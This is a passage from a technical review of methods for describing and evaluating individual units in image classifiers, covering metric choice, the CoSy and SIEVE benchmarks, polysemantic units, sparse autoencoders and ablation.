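$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

These two always rank descriptions in the same order. The third is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision at different levels of recall. The other two are cosine similarity and the ordinary correlation coefficient,

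$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(z_i - \bar z)(c_i - \bar c)}{\sigma_z\,\sigma_c},$$

where $z_i$ is the pooled value on image $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, the bars mark means and the $\sigma$s are standard deviations.

The AUC that INVERT and CoSy use failed the missing-labels test. So did the mean activation difference, which is the unit's mean value on images with the concept minus its mean on the other images. Both failed because they compare images that have the label with a large group that doesn't. If the concept is rare, a few wrongly unlabelled images barely affect that group.

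For example, a unit might have the value 1 on the 100 images that show dogs in a set of 10,000, and 0 on the rest. A description that is too narrow covers only 50 of the dog images. The other 50 make up about 0.5% of the 9,950 images it doesn't cover. A description that is too broad covers all 100 dog images and 100 images without dogs. The scores for these cases are as follows:

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation | AUC | Mean activation difference |
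|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (100 images) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Too narrow (50 images) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Too broad (200 images) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The narrow description misses half of what the unit responds to, but its AUC is almost perfect. With a concept found in half of all images, the same mistake would lower the AUC by about 0.17. An ImageNet class is rarer than the dogs in this example, appearing in one image in a thousand, so the mistake would lower the AUC by only about 0.0003.

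A second version of AUC measures how well the concept's scores pick out the active images. It fails in the opposite way, by hardly penalising descriptions that are too broad. Plain accuracy does badly on both tests because most images neither activate the unit nor contain the concept. In the example, a description that fits no image would be 99% accurate.

#### The tests on pooled units

In one experiment on the 2,048 pooled units of a ResNet-50, deleting half the labels noticeably lowered the AUC for only 46.6% of the units and the mean activation difference for only 46.3%. Correlation, IoU and F1 fell for every unit in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues defined the "correct" concept for each unit as the ImageNet class or broader category with the highest IoU. This gives IoU and F1 an advantage, but it can't explain why correlation did equally well.

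Random deletions don't realistically imitate a description that is too narrow, which leaves out a whole type of image, such as one breed. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on the class outputs of a vision transformer, using real subcategories and broader categories, and mostly the same measures failed.

A good measure must pass the tests, but passing them is not enough. Cosine similarity passes, yet when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in one network, it almost completely lost its ability to rank correct descriptions above incorrect ones, even though adding a constant doesn't change what a unit detects. The other measures were unaffected. The problem matters for pooled units in a ResNet because their activations are never negative and nearly always above zero. Correlation avoids it by subtracting the mean first.

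Correlation also did best on units whose concepts are known in advance, mainly class outputs. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of unit and concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Correlation reached 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, CoSy's version of AUC 0.76, the mean activation difference 0.70 and recall 0.67. This ranking is weaker evidence than the failures on rare concepts, because class outputs may differ from pooled units in ways that affect it, while those failures follow from how the metrics are calculated.

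#### Separate images for the test

Even a good measure can score a description too highly if the test reuses the images that produced it. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the search for a unit's concept as machine learning in reverse. Ordinary training looks for a network that reproduces given labels, while this search starts with an existing network and looks for a concept whose labels reproduce the unit's behaviour. The paper uses this parallel to derive formal guarantees for when a description is trustworthy.

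If a method tries 20,000 words on a set of images, the best-scoring word will owe its score partly to chance features of those images and will tend to do worse on new ones. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend testing a description on images that weren't used to find it.

### Asking people about the whole range of values

Calculating correlation requires knowing whether each image contains the concept, including the many images on which the unit barely activates. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three crowd workers label all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs would cost about $600 per description. They reduced this to $0.72, with two workers and 90 images per description.

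The study chose the 90 images by importance sampling, because a typical ImageNet class has only 50 photographs among the 50,000 and a random 90 would usually contain none of them. An image was more likely to be chosen if the unit's value was far from its mean and SigLIP gave the concept an unusually high or low score. The study then weighted each image to correct for this. An image with 100 times the usual chance of selection counts a hundredth as much, so the estimate still refers to the whole dataset. In tests, this method needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy.

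The other difficulty was that workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. When a concept is rare, this error rate produces far more false positives than true positives. A worker who checked all 50,000 photographs for a class that appears in 50 of them would correctly mark about 44 and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. The study therefore combined the workers' answers with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to appear in each image. One version of the analysis used a prior of 1% for every image, and the other took the prior from SigLIP.

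The study compared five methods on 100 randomly chosen pooled units of a ResNet-50. The table gives the average correlation between a unit's values and the presence of the concept.

| Method | Same prior for all images | Prior from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.178 | 0.211 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.126 | 0.164 |
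| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 |

Linear Explanations is the only one of the five methods that fits a description to a unit's full range of values. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best for this reason, and that methods starting from the top images produce overly specific descriptions. The tests on rare concepts are consistent with this. But Linear Explanations relies on SigLIP, as do the sampling and the results in the second column. In the first column, it leads Describe-and-Dissect by only 0.02, with standard errors of 0.011 and 0.013.

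All the correlations are low. A correlation of 0.21 means the concept accounts for about 4% of the variation in the unit's pooled value. Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is unavoidable, because a yes-or-no label can't reproduce a graded response and the workers' errors lower the figure. Still, a description can seem convincing for a unit's nine top photographs and be a very poor predictor of its value on the other 49,991.

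Correlations from different papers aren't directly comparable either. In an automatic version of this test, with SigLIP in place of the workers, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.19 on the ResNet-50's pooled units. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran what they describe as the same kind of test on the same layer and reported 0.033. They may have converted SigLIP's scores differently or sampled less predictable units. Such figures are more useful for ranking methods within one study than for judging how good a description is.

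### CoSy: making images from the description

Another approach is to generate images of the concept instead of searching for them in a dataset. Kopf and colleagues' CoSy benchmark uses an image generator to make pictures from the description, typically 50. For networks trained on ImageNet, the prompt is "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the description. The network then processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and CoSy averages each feature map to get one value per image.

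The last step compares the two sets of values. CoSy computes the same AUC as INVERT, with the generated images as the ones that show the concept, and a scaled version of the mean activation difference,

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar z_{\text{generated}} - \bar z_{\text{control}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}.$$

If a unit's activation averages 1.2 on the generated images and 0.4 on the control photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the control photographs, its MAD is 4.

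Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy on 50 class outputs from each of four ImageNet classifiers. With the true class names as descriptions, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99, and the average MAD ranged from 6.5 to 13.1. With randomly chosen class names, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.49 and the MAD was close to zero. The random starting point of the image generator hardly affected the results. CoSy can therefore separate correct descriptions from arbitrary ones, but the check doesn't show that it can make finer distinctions, such as between "dog" and "corgi".

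Kopf and colleagues then tested three labelling methods on 50 pooled units from each of several networks.

| Network and training data | Measure | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | AUC | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | MAD | 0.69 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | AUC | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | MAD | −0.08 | 4.98 | 4.62 |
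| ResNet-50, Places365 | AUC | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | MAD | 1.11 | 3.73 | 3.54 |

INVERT has a slight lead on AUC, but it chooses its labels by maximising AUC, and CLIP-Dissect leads on MAD, so the two are best regarded as equal here. MILAN's descriptions of the ResNet-50 units did no better than random ones. Kopf and colleagues point out that MILAN often produces phrases like "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator can't easily draw. A low score can therefore mean that the description is wrong or that the generated pictures don't show what it describes. Looking at the pictures usually shows which.

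The scores also vary between studies. For the same layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, Zaigrajew and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.88 for INVERT, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 here. If two methods in the same table differed by 0.08, the difference would look decisive.

### SIEVE's activation rate

SIEVE, the method from Ji and colleagues that crops and clusters a unit's top images, also tests its concepts on generated images. It first drops indistinct units, keeping only those whose 99th percentile value is more than 10 times their median. For example, it keeps a unit with a 99th percentile of 1.5 and a median of 0.1, a ratio of 15, but would drop that unit if its median were 0.3, a ratio of 5.

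This rule could also remove a unit that reliably detects something common, like grass or sky, because common features raise the median. Varying the cut-off between 4 and 12 changed the final score by less than one percentage point.

To test a proposed concept, SIEVE generates images of it and calculates the activation rate. This is the share of those images on which the unit's value exceeds a threshold $T_k$, set so that only 1% of the probe photographs do:

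$$\mathrm{AR}_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[z_k(x_i) > T_k\big].$$

In one example, SIEVE's candidates for unit 162 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18, drawn from the unit's top photographs, included small round beards and a curly, dense coat. Images of the beards had an activation rate of 26% and images of the coat 98%, so SIEVE rejected the beards and kept the coat.

#### How much of the lead is real

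SIEVE has an average activation rate of 86.3% on the pooled units of a ResNet-50, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, but this gap exaggerates how much better its proposals are. SIEVE discards concepts whose activation rate is below the initial average, then averages the rest. If the beards and the coat were the only two concepts, discarding the lower-scoring one would raise the average from 62% to 98% without improving any description. When Ji and colleagues left out this verification step, SIEVE's rate was 72.9%, so the step accounts for nearly half of the lead over CLIP-Dissect. Some of the remaining 15 points may come from leaving out indistinct units.

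Discarding bad labels is a legitimate way to improve a method, and users who want a few reliable labels may prefer it. But a fair comparison would also report how many units are left without a description, or apply the same filter to every method's labels.

#### A score that rewards narrow descriptions

The activation rate measures only whether the unit is active when the concept is present. It is a form of precision, and it can favour descriptions that are too narrow.

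The 1% threshold makes this worse for broad concepts. ImageNet's validation set has 118 dog breeds with 50 photographs each, or 5,900 dogs, but only 500 photographs can be in a unit's top 1%. Even if a unit responded only to dogs, at most 8.5% of the dog photographs could exceed the threshold. If all 50 photographs of one breed were among the 500, that breed's rate would be 100%. Recall would instead be 100% for "dog" and 10% for the breed. The rate for "dog" may be much higher on generated images, which often show a typical dog in close-up, but the narrow label is still likely to score higher.

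CoSy has the same bias for a related reason. It labels the generated pictures as showing the concept and the control photographs as not showing it, although some of the photographs may well show it, so its labels are incomplete. Oikarinen and colleagues note that AUC and the mean activation difference suit this situation because they are insensitive to missing labels. This insensitivity also prevents them from detecting a description that is too narrow. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that CoSy may favour specific concepts, which is partly why they added their correlation test.

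### What generated images can and cannot show

Generated images have an important advantage over a unit's top photographs because they let the researcher experiment on the input, choosing what the image shows and then observing the unit's response. This can expose a concept that happened to accompany the real cause in the probe dataset, as the beards apparently did. But a generator changes the whole image, including features the researcher didn't ask it to change.

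The background of a generated image can make a wrong description seem right, as it can with top photographs. A unit that responds only to blue water will pass a test for "snorkeller", because images generated from that prompt usually contain blue water too. More images from the same prompt won't help, but separate prompts for a snorkeller in a white studio and for an empty blue sea would help show which one the unit responds to.

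Size is a particular problem for pooled units, because a spatial mean depends on how much of the map is active as well as on how strongly. In the earlier example, the dog covers four of the 49 cells at 3.0, the other cells are at 0.1, and the pooled value is 0.34. A close-up in which the dog covers 25 cells at the same strength gives (75 + 2.4)/49, or 1.58, which is almost five times as high even though no cell responds more strongly. CoSy's standard prompt specifies a close-up, so its images may produce higher pooled values than nearly all the control photographs partly because of their framing.

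Two of Kopf and colleagues' results suggest that framing doesn't create high scores by itself. Generated images produced only slightly higher values on class outputs than real photographs of the same class. Images generated from MILAN's descriptions with the same close-up prompt scored no higher than ordinary photographs on the ResNet-50's pooled units. Framing probably inflates the scores of descriptions that are at least partly right. Varying the object's size in the prompts would show how much, as would a comparison with close-ups of similar things, such as foxes for a unit labelled "dog", which would have the same framing and style.

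Generated pictures of one concept also tend to look alike. Kopf and colleagues used CLIP to compare pictures generated from the same close-up prompt and found an average similarity of 0.89, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between generated and real images of the same class was 0.72. Fifty generated pictures therefore provide much less evidence than fifty independent photographs would. Kopf and colleagues also generated images for "ladybug", "pug" and increasingly general categories that contain them, up to "entity". The pictures did not become more varied as the categories became broader, so a test of the description "animal" may cover only a few kinds of animal.

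The test is also limited to what the generator can draw well. Ji and colleagues tried it on a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, which look very different from the generator's usual output. SIEVE's activation rate was 75.5% on this network, compared with 84.4% on a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary scenes. CLIP-Dissect's rates were 43.2% and 56.9%. The rates may have been lower on the satellite network because the descriptions were worse or because the generated images were unconvincing.

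#### Removing the object from a real photograph

Editing a photograph changes less than generating a new one. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image model to edit photographs, removing only the object named in a unit's description. Removing a volcano brought the value of one pooled ResNet-50 unit close to zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another. Removing or altering a barometer lowered the value of a third. The edits were meant to leave the rest of the scene unchanged, which makes it less likely that the background caused the drops.

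These are selected examples. In some images the editing model left the object in place or introduced visible artefacts, so it was unclear whether the description or the edit was at fault. Removing an unrelated object of similar size from the same photograph would help to separate the two. The experiment also can't show that a description is broad enough. If a unit responds to all trains, removing a steam train will lower its value, and "steam train" will seem correct.

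#### Combining the two questions

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision with generated images and recall with real photographs, then combining the two into an F1 score. Both measurements are practical because the generator supplies images of the concept and people need to check only the unit's top photographs.

Suppose a pooled unit responds to dogs of every breed. If the description is "corgi", the unit might be active on all the generated images, but only 10% of its top photographs would show corgis, so the F1 score would be 0.18. If the description is "dog", the unit might be active on 80% of the generated images, and all its top photographs would show dogs, so the F1 score would be 0.89. CoSy's AUC and the activation rate could both rank "corgi" above "dog".

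## Units that respond to more than one thing

Some units get a low score for every description because no single description fits them. For example, *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) found that unit 1381 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 responds to both printed letters and orcas.

A pooled unit's top images can look mixed for three reasons. The channel may respond to unrelated patterns, which makes the unit polysemantic. Its cells may respond to different parts of one kind of scene, and pooling averages those responses together. Or the images may share a property that the observer has missed.

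### Telling the explanations apart

Unit maps and cropped patches can usually separate these cases. For each top image, an analyst can crop the photograph around every separate active region in the unit map, not only the strongest. The analyst can then convert the crops into vectors with a model such as CLIP and group similar vectors into clusters, as SIEVE does before it names a unit.

| Explanation | Unit maps | Clusters of crops | Further check |
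|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated patterns | Active over one pattern in some images and another pattern in others | Each cluster draws on different images | Show each pattern alone on a plain background |
| Parts of one scene | Active over several different things in the same image | One image supplies crops to several clusters | Cover one part and see whether the cells over the others change |
| A missed shared property | Active over similar details of different objects | Clusters follow the type of object | Show the property without the objects, and the objects without the property |

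Averaging can make a pooled unit appear to respond to a whole scene when its cells respond only to separate objects. Suppose a bed raises six of a map's 49 cells to 1.5, a lamp raises three others to 2.0, and the rest stay at zero. A photograph with both has a pooled value of 15/49, or 0.31, compared with 0.18 for the bed alone and 0.12 for the lamp alone. The top images will therefore mostly show furnished bedrooms, even if no cell responds to bedrooms. If covering the bed also lowers the cells over the lamp, those cells depend on the wider scene.

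Shared properties are easy to miss when the objects look very different. Unit 271 in the same ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP put the dogs and the windmills in separate clusters, so a test based on CLIP would count this unit as polysemantic.

PURE groups images by how the unit's value arose instead of by appearance. For each of the 100 images with the highest maximum in the unit's map, it calculates how much each channel $i$ in the layer below contributed:

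$$R_i = A_i \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}.$$

It then clusters these lists of contributions and treats each cluster as a separate "virtual" unit. Dreyer and colleagues note that the contributions can be similar for images that CLIP places far apart, especially when the shared property is abstract. Crops that form separate clusters by appearance but not by contribution may therefore share a property worth looking for. This is only a hint, because the channels in the layer below may be polysemantic too.

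### Unit 4e:55

The best-known polysemantic unit is channel 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, usually written 4e:55. *Feature Visualization* produced images of cats, foxes and cars for this unit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) say it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argue that these share no hidden property, because the optimised images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

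In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) considered whether a unit that responds to both cats and cars detects a feature they share, the similar look of cats' eyes and car headlights. They rejected this explanation because the optimised images show a coherent cat's head as well as the chrome and corners of a car. They concluded that the unit detects "cat or car".

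This argument is persuasive but depends heavily on optimised images, which can contain details that the unit doesn't need. Covering the headlights in photographs of cars would test the headlight explanation more directly.

Two more blocks of layers come between unit 4e:55 and the network's average, so it is also not a pooled unit. If a final channel behaved the same way, its pooled value would be ambiguous. Four cells at 3.0 would give 12/49 whether they lay over a cat or a car, and the linear head would multiply that value by the same weight either way. The unit map would show which one produced the value in a particular photograph.

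Some units are hard to classify as responding to either a shared property or unrelated patterns. Goh and colleagues found a unit in CLIP that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The written words look alike, but the unit also responds to other things associated with each of them. Goh and colleagues call such units "conjoined", though they haven't ruled out that the overlaps are coincidences.

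### How common polysemantic units are

Goh and colleagues checked 50 units from CLIP's last convolutional layer by hand. They classified 38 (76%) as interpretable, 9 (18%) as polysemantic with interpretable parts, and 3 (6%) as not yet interpretable. They give a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the interpretable share. The same calculation gives roughly 7% to 29% for the polysemantic share.

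These units were channels before pooling, and these CLIP models use attention pooling, so the classification doesn't describe pooled units in the sense used here. The article doesn't specify how each map was reduced to one value to select the top images. The classification was based on optimised images, top images and the written words that activated each unit most, so it could have missed unrelated patterns that produce only moderate values.

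For ResNet-50, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each unit's top 100 images, used CLIP to divide the crops into two clusters, and compared distances between clusters with distances within them. The difference between these distances was clearly larger for "a few hundred" of the 2,048 units, which suggests that these are more polysemantic than the rest. But when they inspected five randomly chosen units, they judged three to be polysemantic. That would be surprising if only about 15% of all units were polysemantic, so the count evidently depends a lot on the criterion.

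Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, scored every channel in the last two stages of a ResNet-50. Each channel's score is the product of three measures, computed on the 50 patches that activated it most: how well the patches separate into clusters, how closely the clusters match class labels, and how clearly CLIP can name each cluster. Channel 1680 scored high because its patches split 54% to 46% between column-like structures and foliage, while channel 1721 scored lower because it responded consistently to dogs' faces. Scores were higher in the last stage than in the one before, and most high-scoring channels had two or three clusters.

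I would not rely on this index to count polysemantic units. It allows only two to five clusters, so a single cluster can never be the best fit. To estimate chance clustering, Gupta and Kumar randomly rotate the patches' CLIP vectors, but a rotation preserves the distances between the vectors and therefore any clusters. The ranking of channels is also unstable. With 40 patches instead of 50, it correlated only 0.42 with the original.

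For ten high-scoring channels, Gupta and Kumar also replaced the most activating patch of an image with other patches. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range, while a patch from the other cluster lowered it. They regard this as causal evidence for the clusters. But a channel that responds to either of two patterns should stay active when one replaces the other. The drop may mean that the new patch didn't fit its surroundings, or that the channel needs more context than the patch contains.

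### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, which Olah and colleagues suggest lets a network represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several of them.

Suppose a layer has two units and three features. A cat raises unit 1 by 1, a car raises unit 2 by 1, and a fox raises both by 1. Neither unit alone identifies a fox, but their sum minus 1 is positive only for a fox. This works as long as a cat and a car rarely occupy the same cell.

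Averaging removes that protection because it combines things from different cells. In an image with two cells, a cat in one and a car in the other might give two units the values (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a mean of (0.5, 0.5). A fox in one cell and nothing in the other would give (1, 1) and (0, 0), which have the same mean. The linear head can't distinguish these images, even though their values differ before averaging.

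Superposition and polysemanticity are different. Researchers first noticed polysemantic units by looking inside trained networks, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts, whereas superposition is a hypothesis about how networks store features. Units can be polysemantic without superposition. If a cat gives the values (1, 0.5) and a car gives (0.5, 1), each unit responds to both animals and vehicles, but two units are enough to separate two features exactly. *MonoQPM* (2026) studies polysemantic units in a classifier whose sparse, binary final layer rules out superposition. It models each polysemantic unit as responding to one concept or another, not to both together.

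### Directions and the average

If a feature is spread over several units, a weighted combination of units may be easier to interpret than any one of them. Such a combination is called a direction. With weights $v_k$, its value in one cell is $\sum_k v_k A_k(i,j)$, and its mean over the map is

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\sum_k v_k A_k(i,j) = \sum_k v_k z_k.$$

Applying a direction to the activations in each cell and then averaging the results gives the same number as applying it to the pooled values. A direction has a map, just as a unit does, and the class activation map is an example.

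Most directions are no easier to interpret than single units. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do, which agrees with Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment. Researchers hope that some well-chosen directions are clearer than the units, and sparse autoencoders are the most popular way to search for them.

### Why sparse autoencoders don't commute with the average

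A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce a layer's values from a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. If $h$ holds the values of all the channels in one cell, a typical version computes

$$s = \max\big(0,\ W_e(h-b) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d\, s + b.$$

Training adjusts the matrices and constants so that $\hat h$ is close to $h$ and most entries of $s$ are zero. There are usually several times as many features as channels. The first step is called the encoder and the second the decoder.

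The encoder contains a threshold, so applying it before averaging can give a different result from applying it afterward. For example, if a feature is $f(h)=\max(0, h-1)$ and four cells have the values 4, 0, 0 and 0, applying $f$ to each cell gives 3, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.75. Averaging the cells first gives 1, and $f(1)=0$. An encoder applied to the pooled value therefore outputs zero for a feature that is strongly present in one cell.

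With this kind of threshold, encoding the average never gives a higher value than averaging the codes. The two are equal if every cell is above the threshold or every cell is below it, so the loss mainly affects small objects. Some autoencoders instead keep only the $k$ largest features, and then the error can go either way. Suppose $k=1$ and two features have the values (3, 2) in one cell and (0, 2) in another. Selecting within each cell gives (3, 0) and (0, 2), with a mean of (1.5, 1). Averaging first gives (1.5, 2), and selection then keeps (0, 2), which removes the first feature and doubles the second.

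#### Training on pooled or spatial vectors

An autoencoder trained on pooled vectors learns from the same values the linear head receives, so it may find useful combinations of things that occur together in an image. But there is only one pooled vector per image, and a small object may change it too little to activate its own feature. The autoencoder also can't be expected to give reliable maps when applied to single cells, because they have higher peaks and more zeros than the averages it was trained on.

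Training on spatial vectors, one for each cell, gives features that apply to particular places. ImageNet's training images give about 63 million such vectors in ResNet-50's last convolutional layer. The features can still explain a pooled value, because the decoder is linear. If $\bar s_m$ is the mean of feature $m$ over the cells, then

$$z_k \approx b_k + \sum_m W_{d,k,m}\,\bar s_m.$$

A sparse autoencoder splits a polysemantic pooled unit's activation into contributions from separate features, apart from the average reconstruction error. The correct order is to encode each cell of the feature map and then average the codes. The averaged code may no longer be sparse, since 49 cells with 32 active features each could contribute up to 1,568 different features in one image.

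Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that most autoencoders for vision models are trained on one vector per image. They trained theirs on patches. To summarise an image, they averaged the original vectors if the model didn't supply a summary, but took the maximum of each autoencoder feature over the patches. In the four-cell example, that maximum is 3, the mean code is 0.75 and the code of the mean is 0. All three are legitimate measurements, but only the mean code can be substituted into the formula for $z_k$.

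### Results in convolutional networks

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as the channels it was trained on. The training covered about 5 billion spatial vectors, taken from ten positions per image. The features included detectors for curve orientations that no single unit covers.

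Gorton also split a polysemantic unit, channel 359 in layer mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder represented it mainly with two single-curve features and one remaining double-curve feature. When Gorton increased the penalty on active features, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. This suggests that the double-curve feature came from imperfect training of the autoencoder. Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic survey.

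Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to layers mixed4a to mixed4e, the last of which contains unit 4e:55. Each autoencoder had 16 times as many features as channels, kept 32 active, and was trained on about a billion vectors. In most of these layers, the features that drew mainly on the 5×5 filters concerned animals, including their poses, body parts and species. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used spatial vectors from the final stage of a ConvNeXt trained to recognise aircraft.

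Gorton and Bozoukov both favoured positions with large activations, to avoid using most of the computation on backgrounds. This is sensible for finding features, but a pooled value also includes the background cells. Anyone who uses an autoencoder trained this way to explain pooled values should first check its reconstruction error over all cells.

It is also hard to measure whether the features are interpretable. Chiaburu and colleagues had a language model infer a feature's concept from captions of image patches, then predict the feature's activation on other patches. The accuracy of these predictions did not correlate with standard measures such as reconstruction error, sparsity and the similarity of the features' directions, nor did those measures correlate with one another. These tests used transformers, but we should be cautious about convolutional networks too, because a sparse code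 that reconstructs a layer well may still consist of features that people can't interpret.

### Splitting units exactly

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the original values. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) divides a unit into subunits without approximation. Like PURE, it clusters the contributions from the layer below, but for single cells or transformer patches instead of whole images. It then divides the unit's incoming weights among the clusters. If an earlier channel matters mainly for oceans, the "ocean" subunit gets the whole weight from that channel. Weights that don't clearly belong to one cluster are shared equally. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so their values add up to the original value before any activation function.

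Bağcı and colleagues tested the method on DINOv2, a transformer. The table compares it, in percentages, with several sparse autoencoders, each with eight times as many features as the original layer has units. "Coherence" measures how similar the model's internal representations of a unit's top images are. "Predictability" is the correlation between a unit's activation and the prediction from a single concept. "Reconstruction" is the share of the original variation that each method preserves.

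| Method | Coherence | Predictability | Reconstruction | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100 | 84.3 |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 26.7 | 88.6 | 82.2 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 33.0 | 84.8 | 81.3 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90.3 | 82.9 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 8.1 | 99.97 | 84.3 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100 | 84.3 |

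DUNE's lead in predictability is small, and three vision-language models comparing sets of top images chose those from Semi-NMF, an older linear method. DUNE's clearest advantage is that it loses none of the variation, while Semi-NMF reconstructs only 57%. DUNE's results are also more consistent across repeated runs on the same data, with an average subunit similarity of 92%, compared with 87% for the Archetypal autoencoder and 13% for a basic one. A feature named in one run of a basic autoencoder may therefore have no counterpart in the next.

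In a pooled ResNet-50 unit, the subunits' means may not add up to the pooled value, because a ReLU comes between the subunits' sum and the average. Suppose two subunits have the values 3 and −1 in one cell, and 1 and −3 in another. Their sums are 2 and −2, which the ReLU turns into 2 and 0, so the pooled value is 1. The subunits' own means are 2 and −2, which add up to 0. Setting both subunits to zero wherever the whole unit is inactive solves this, because their means are then 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1. The shortcut from the previous block also contributes to each cell, so a complete split has to include it as a separate part.

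## Whether the network relies on what a unit detects

Suppose a pooled unit responds only to water. We can accurately describe it as a water detector without knowing whether the classifier uses water to recognise otters. That depends on the linear head's weight from this unit to the "otter" class. If the weight is large and positive, water strongly raises the otter score, which helps the classifier recognise otters in most photographs but makes it more likely to miss an otter on a lawn.

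### Removing a unit

The usual test of reliance is ablation, which means fixing a unit at a value that doesn't depend on the image and measuring how the output changes. In earlier layers, the change passes through further filters and ReLUs, so researchers have to run the network to find its effect. At the pooled layer, the effect follows from the head's weighted sum. Setting unit $k$ to zero changes the logit of every class $c$ by exactly

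$$\Delta y_c = -w_{c,k}\, z_k.$$

Suppose the water unit has the value 0.8, with weights of 1.5 for "otter", 1.2 for "beaver" and −0.5 for "armadillo". Setting it to zero lowers the otter logit by 1.2 and the beaver logit by 0.96, and raises the armadillo logit by 0.4. The otter logit's lead over beaver shrinks by only 0.24, while its lead over armadillo shrinks by 1.6. A unit can therefore contribute a lot to a class's score but hardly affect the choice between that class and its closest rival.

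### Choosing the replacement value

Zero seems the obvious value for an absent unit, but pooled values in a ResNet-50 are almost never exactly zero at the standard image size. Replacing the value by the unit's average $\bar z_k$ over many images is often a fairer test. The two tests differ by a constant:

$$-w_{c,k}\, z_k = w_{c,k}(\bar z_k - z_k) - w_{c,k}\,\bar z_k.$$

The first term on the right is the effect of replacing the value with its average. The second is the same for every image, so it acts like a change to the class's constant $b_c$. For example, if a unit has the value 0.5 on every image and a weight of 4 for one class, replacing the value with its average changes nothing. Setting it to zero lowers that class's logit by 2 on every image, which could ruin the class's accuracy even though the unit carries no information about any image.

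Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation can damage a network: deletion, which removes information the network was using, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information, such as a value that makes the later layers process one image as if it were another. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement value that harms performance least. For the median component in a small language model, ablation with this constant harmed performance only 11% as much as ablation with zero, and 33% as much as ablation with the average. Most of the apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from the choice of zero. These components were much larger than a single pooled unit, so the percentages may not carry over, but the best constant for a pooled unit is easy to find because it is only one number.

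By contrast, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in an earlier paper, *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, that replacing feature maps with zeros did significantly less damage than replacing them with averages in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged each cell of a map separately and removed many maps in succession. A likely reason for the difference is that single cells are often zero after a ReLU, whereas a whole grid of averages is a pattern that no photograph produces. Neither point applies to a single pooled value. Still, if a unit is near zero on most images and very high on a few, its average may also be a rare value. Substituting values from randomly chosen images avoids this problem.

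### Whether selective units matter more

Much of the work on interpreting units assumes that a unit with a clear preference is also important to the network. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a class selectivity index. If $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's mean value on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean over all other classes, then

$$s = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

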